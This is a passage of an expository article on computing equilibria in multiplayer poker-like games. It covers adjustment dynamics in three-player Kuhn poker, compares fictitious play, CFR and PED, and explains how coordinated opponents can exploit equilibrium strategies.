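In a more realistic version, players are dealt actual cards and estimate their opponents' frequencies from the last L hands. With a pot of 9 chips and slow adjustment, the frequencies stayed close to an equilibrium. When players adjusted ten times faster and L was 192, the frequencies swung widely and regularly. A longer memory makes the estimates more accurate but more out of date. The swings slightly favoured the third player, whose average profit was 0.254 chips per hand, compared with 0.233 at the nearby equilibrium.

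All three players may bet in the game that Billingham (2017), in *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker*, analyses. A player with the jack must still check or fold, which leaves eleven frequencies. Their long-run behaviour depends on the size of the pot:

| Pot in chips | Behaviour of the frequencies |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | periodic |
| 3 to 3.21 | long chaotic phase |
| 3.21 to 3.5 | oscillating around an equilibrium |
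| 3.5 to 4 | periodic |
| 4 to 4.31 | long chaotic phase |
| above 4.31 | some periodic, others close to periodic for a long time |

The frequencies never converged to an equilibrium from any other starting point that Billingham tried. When they started near some equilibria, they stayed close without settling, and the other equilibria were unstable. The chaotic phases ended with every frequency close to 0 or 1, which Billingham thinks is probably an artefact of the factor f(1 − f). An ordinary pot of three one-chip antes lies exactly on the boundary between periodic and chaotic behaviour.

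These results do not imply that fictitious play would fail in the same games. Billingham's adjustment rule has the same form as the replicator dynamics, which circle the equilibrium forever in matching pennies, even though fictitious play converges there. Billingham also followed the current frequencies, whereas fictitious play outputs an average. Even in the chaotic phases, each player's accumulated profit stayed close to what one of the equilibria would have given.

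### Fictitious play against regret minimization

Ganzfried compared fictitious play with the basic form of CFR on payoff tables filled with random numbers between 0 and 1. The games with three or more players were not zero-sum. The table gives the largest amount that any one player could gain by deviating after 10,000 rounds, averaged over at least 10,000 games:

| Players | Actions per player | CFR | Fictitious play |
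|---|---|---|---|
| 2, zero-sum | 10 | 0.0028 | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0077 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.066 | 0.054 |

CFR was better in the larger two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play was better in nearly all the settings with more players, and the two tied in the rest. On nine kinds of structured five-player games, fictitious play did better on six, and neither was clearly better on the other three. Neither method reliably solved the random games. With ten actions, the average error of fictitious play was about 12 times as large in the three-player games as in the two-player zero-sum games.

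Results in poker are less uniform. Ganzfried cites earlier experiments in which CFR came close to equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but not in three-player Leduc poker. In June 2026, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* compared both methods with a new one on three-player Kuhn poker with five and six cards. An exact solver took 1.1 seconds to solve the four-card game but had not solved the five-card game after eight hours.

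The new method, PED, lowers the gap directly. In each round it computes every player's best response, finds the small change to the realization weights that would lower the gap fastest, and takes a step in that direction. If the step produces invalid weights, PED moves to the nearest valid ones. The gap is not convex with three players, so PED is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium either.

The results include both the gap and the largest gain of any single player. PED minimises the gap because it changes more smoothly than the largest gain. In the five-card game, minimising the gap reduced the largest gain to 0.0016 after 20,000 rounds, compared with 0.0236 when the program minimised the largest gain directly.

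PED improved slowly but almost without interruption in both games. With five cards, CFR did very well for a few hundred rounds and then became much worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but oscillated, and it ended close to PED on the largest gain but clearly behind it on the gap. With six cards, fictitious play was the best of the three on both measures and PED was the worst. The ranking remains open because it reversed between the games, and the tests covered only two closely related games and one starting point.

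Combining the methods gave the best results. The program ran fictitious play for 1,000 rounds, took the strategies from the round where the largest gain was smallest, and improved them with PED. Both measures then fell well below 0.0001. Oscillation does little harm in the first stage, because the program can keep the strategies from a good round and discard the worse ones that follow.

### Why an equilibrium strategy protects less

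An equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but with three players it only ensures that nobody gains by deviating alone. Two opponents who change their strategies together may be able to win more from the third.

In an example from Buck and colleagues, three players each choose 1, 2 or 3. If exactly two of them match, each of those two pays a chip to the player who didn't match. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose at random with equal probabilities, and nobody then wins or loses on average. If two players instead agree always to choose different numbers, the third player, still choosing at random, matches one of them two thirds of the time and so loses an average of 2/3 of a chip per round. If the partners also vary their pair of numbers at random, the third player's average loss is the same whichever number that player chooses.

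The equilibrium in Guts is also vulnerable to coordinated opponents. Two coordinated players can win about 1.3% of the third player's ante per game, even if the third player uses the best defence. About 86% of the time, both partners use a threshold of 0.68. Otherwise, one always holds and the other uses a threshold of 0.86. Larger coalitions win more, up to about 12% of the ante for 15 players against one.

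Fictitious play did not find this coalition. The coalition is not an equilibrium, because each partner would earn more by leaving it. Players who choose independently also cannot coordinate when to switch. Even when two players counted their combined winnings as their payoff, fictitious play converged to the ordinary threshold of 1/√2.

Adding the "Weenie rule" can restore the protection. Under this rule, if everyone drops, the player with the best hand must match the pot. The equilibrium threshold for three players is then 1/√3, or about 0.58, and Buck and colleagues show that no coalition of the other two can beat a player who uses it. Their numerical checks gave the same result for four and five players.

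A player can also suffer when everyone keeps to an equilibrium. In Billingham's game where only the third player may bet, but without the further restrictions, the third player can choose any total bluffing frequency between 1/3 and 2/5 when the pot is 5 chips. The choice does not affect the third player's profit, but moving from the lowest to the highest frequency raises the first player's average loss from 0.042 to 0.050 chips per hand, and the second player gains the difference. In repeated play, two players could use this freedom to help each other.

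Another difficulty is that strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. In the first Jacob game, the player who chooses 2 wins if the others choose 1. If each player uses the strategy from the equilibrium that favours them, all three choose 2 and nobody wins anything. Any one of them could then gain 4 chips by switching to 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be at equilibrium.

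Strategies computed without these guarantees can still win. Ganzfried reports that an equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker beat various programs written for a class project. CFR combined with search during play produced a superhuman program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em.
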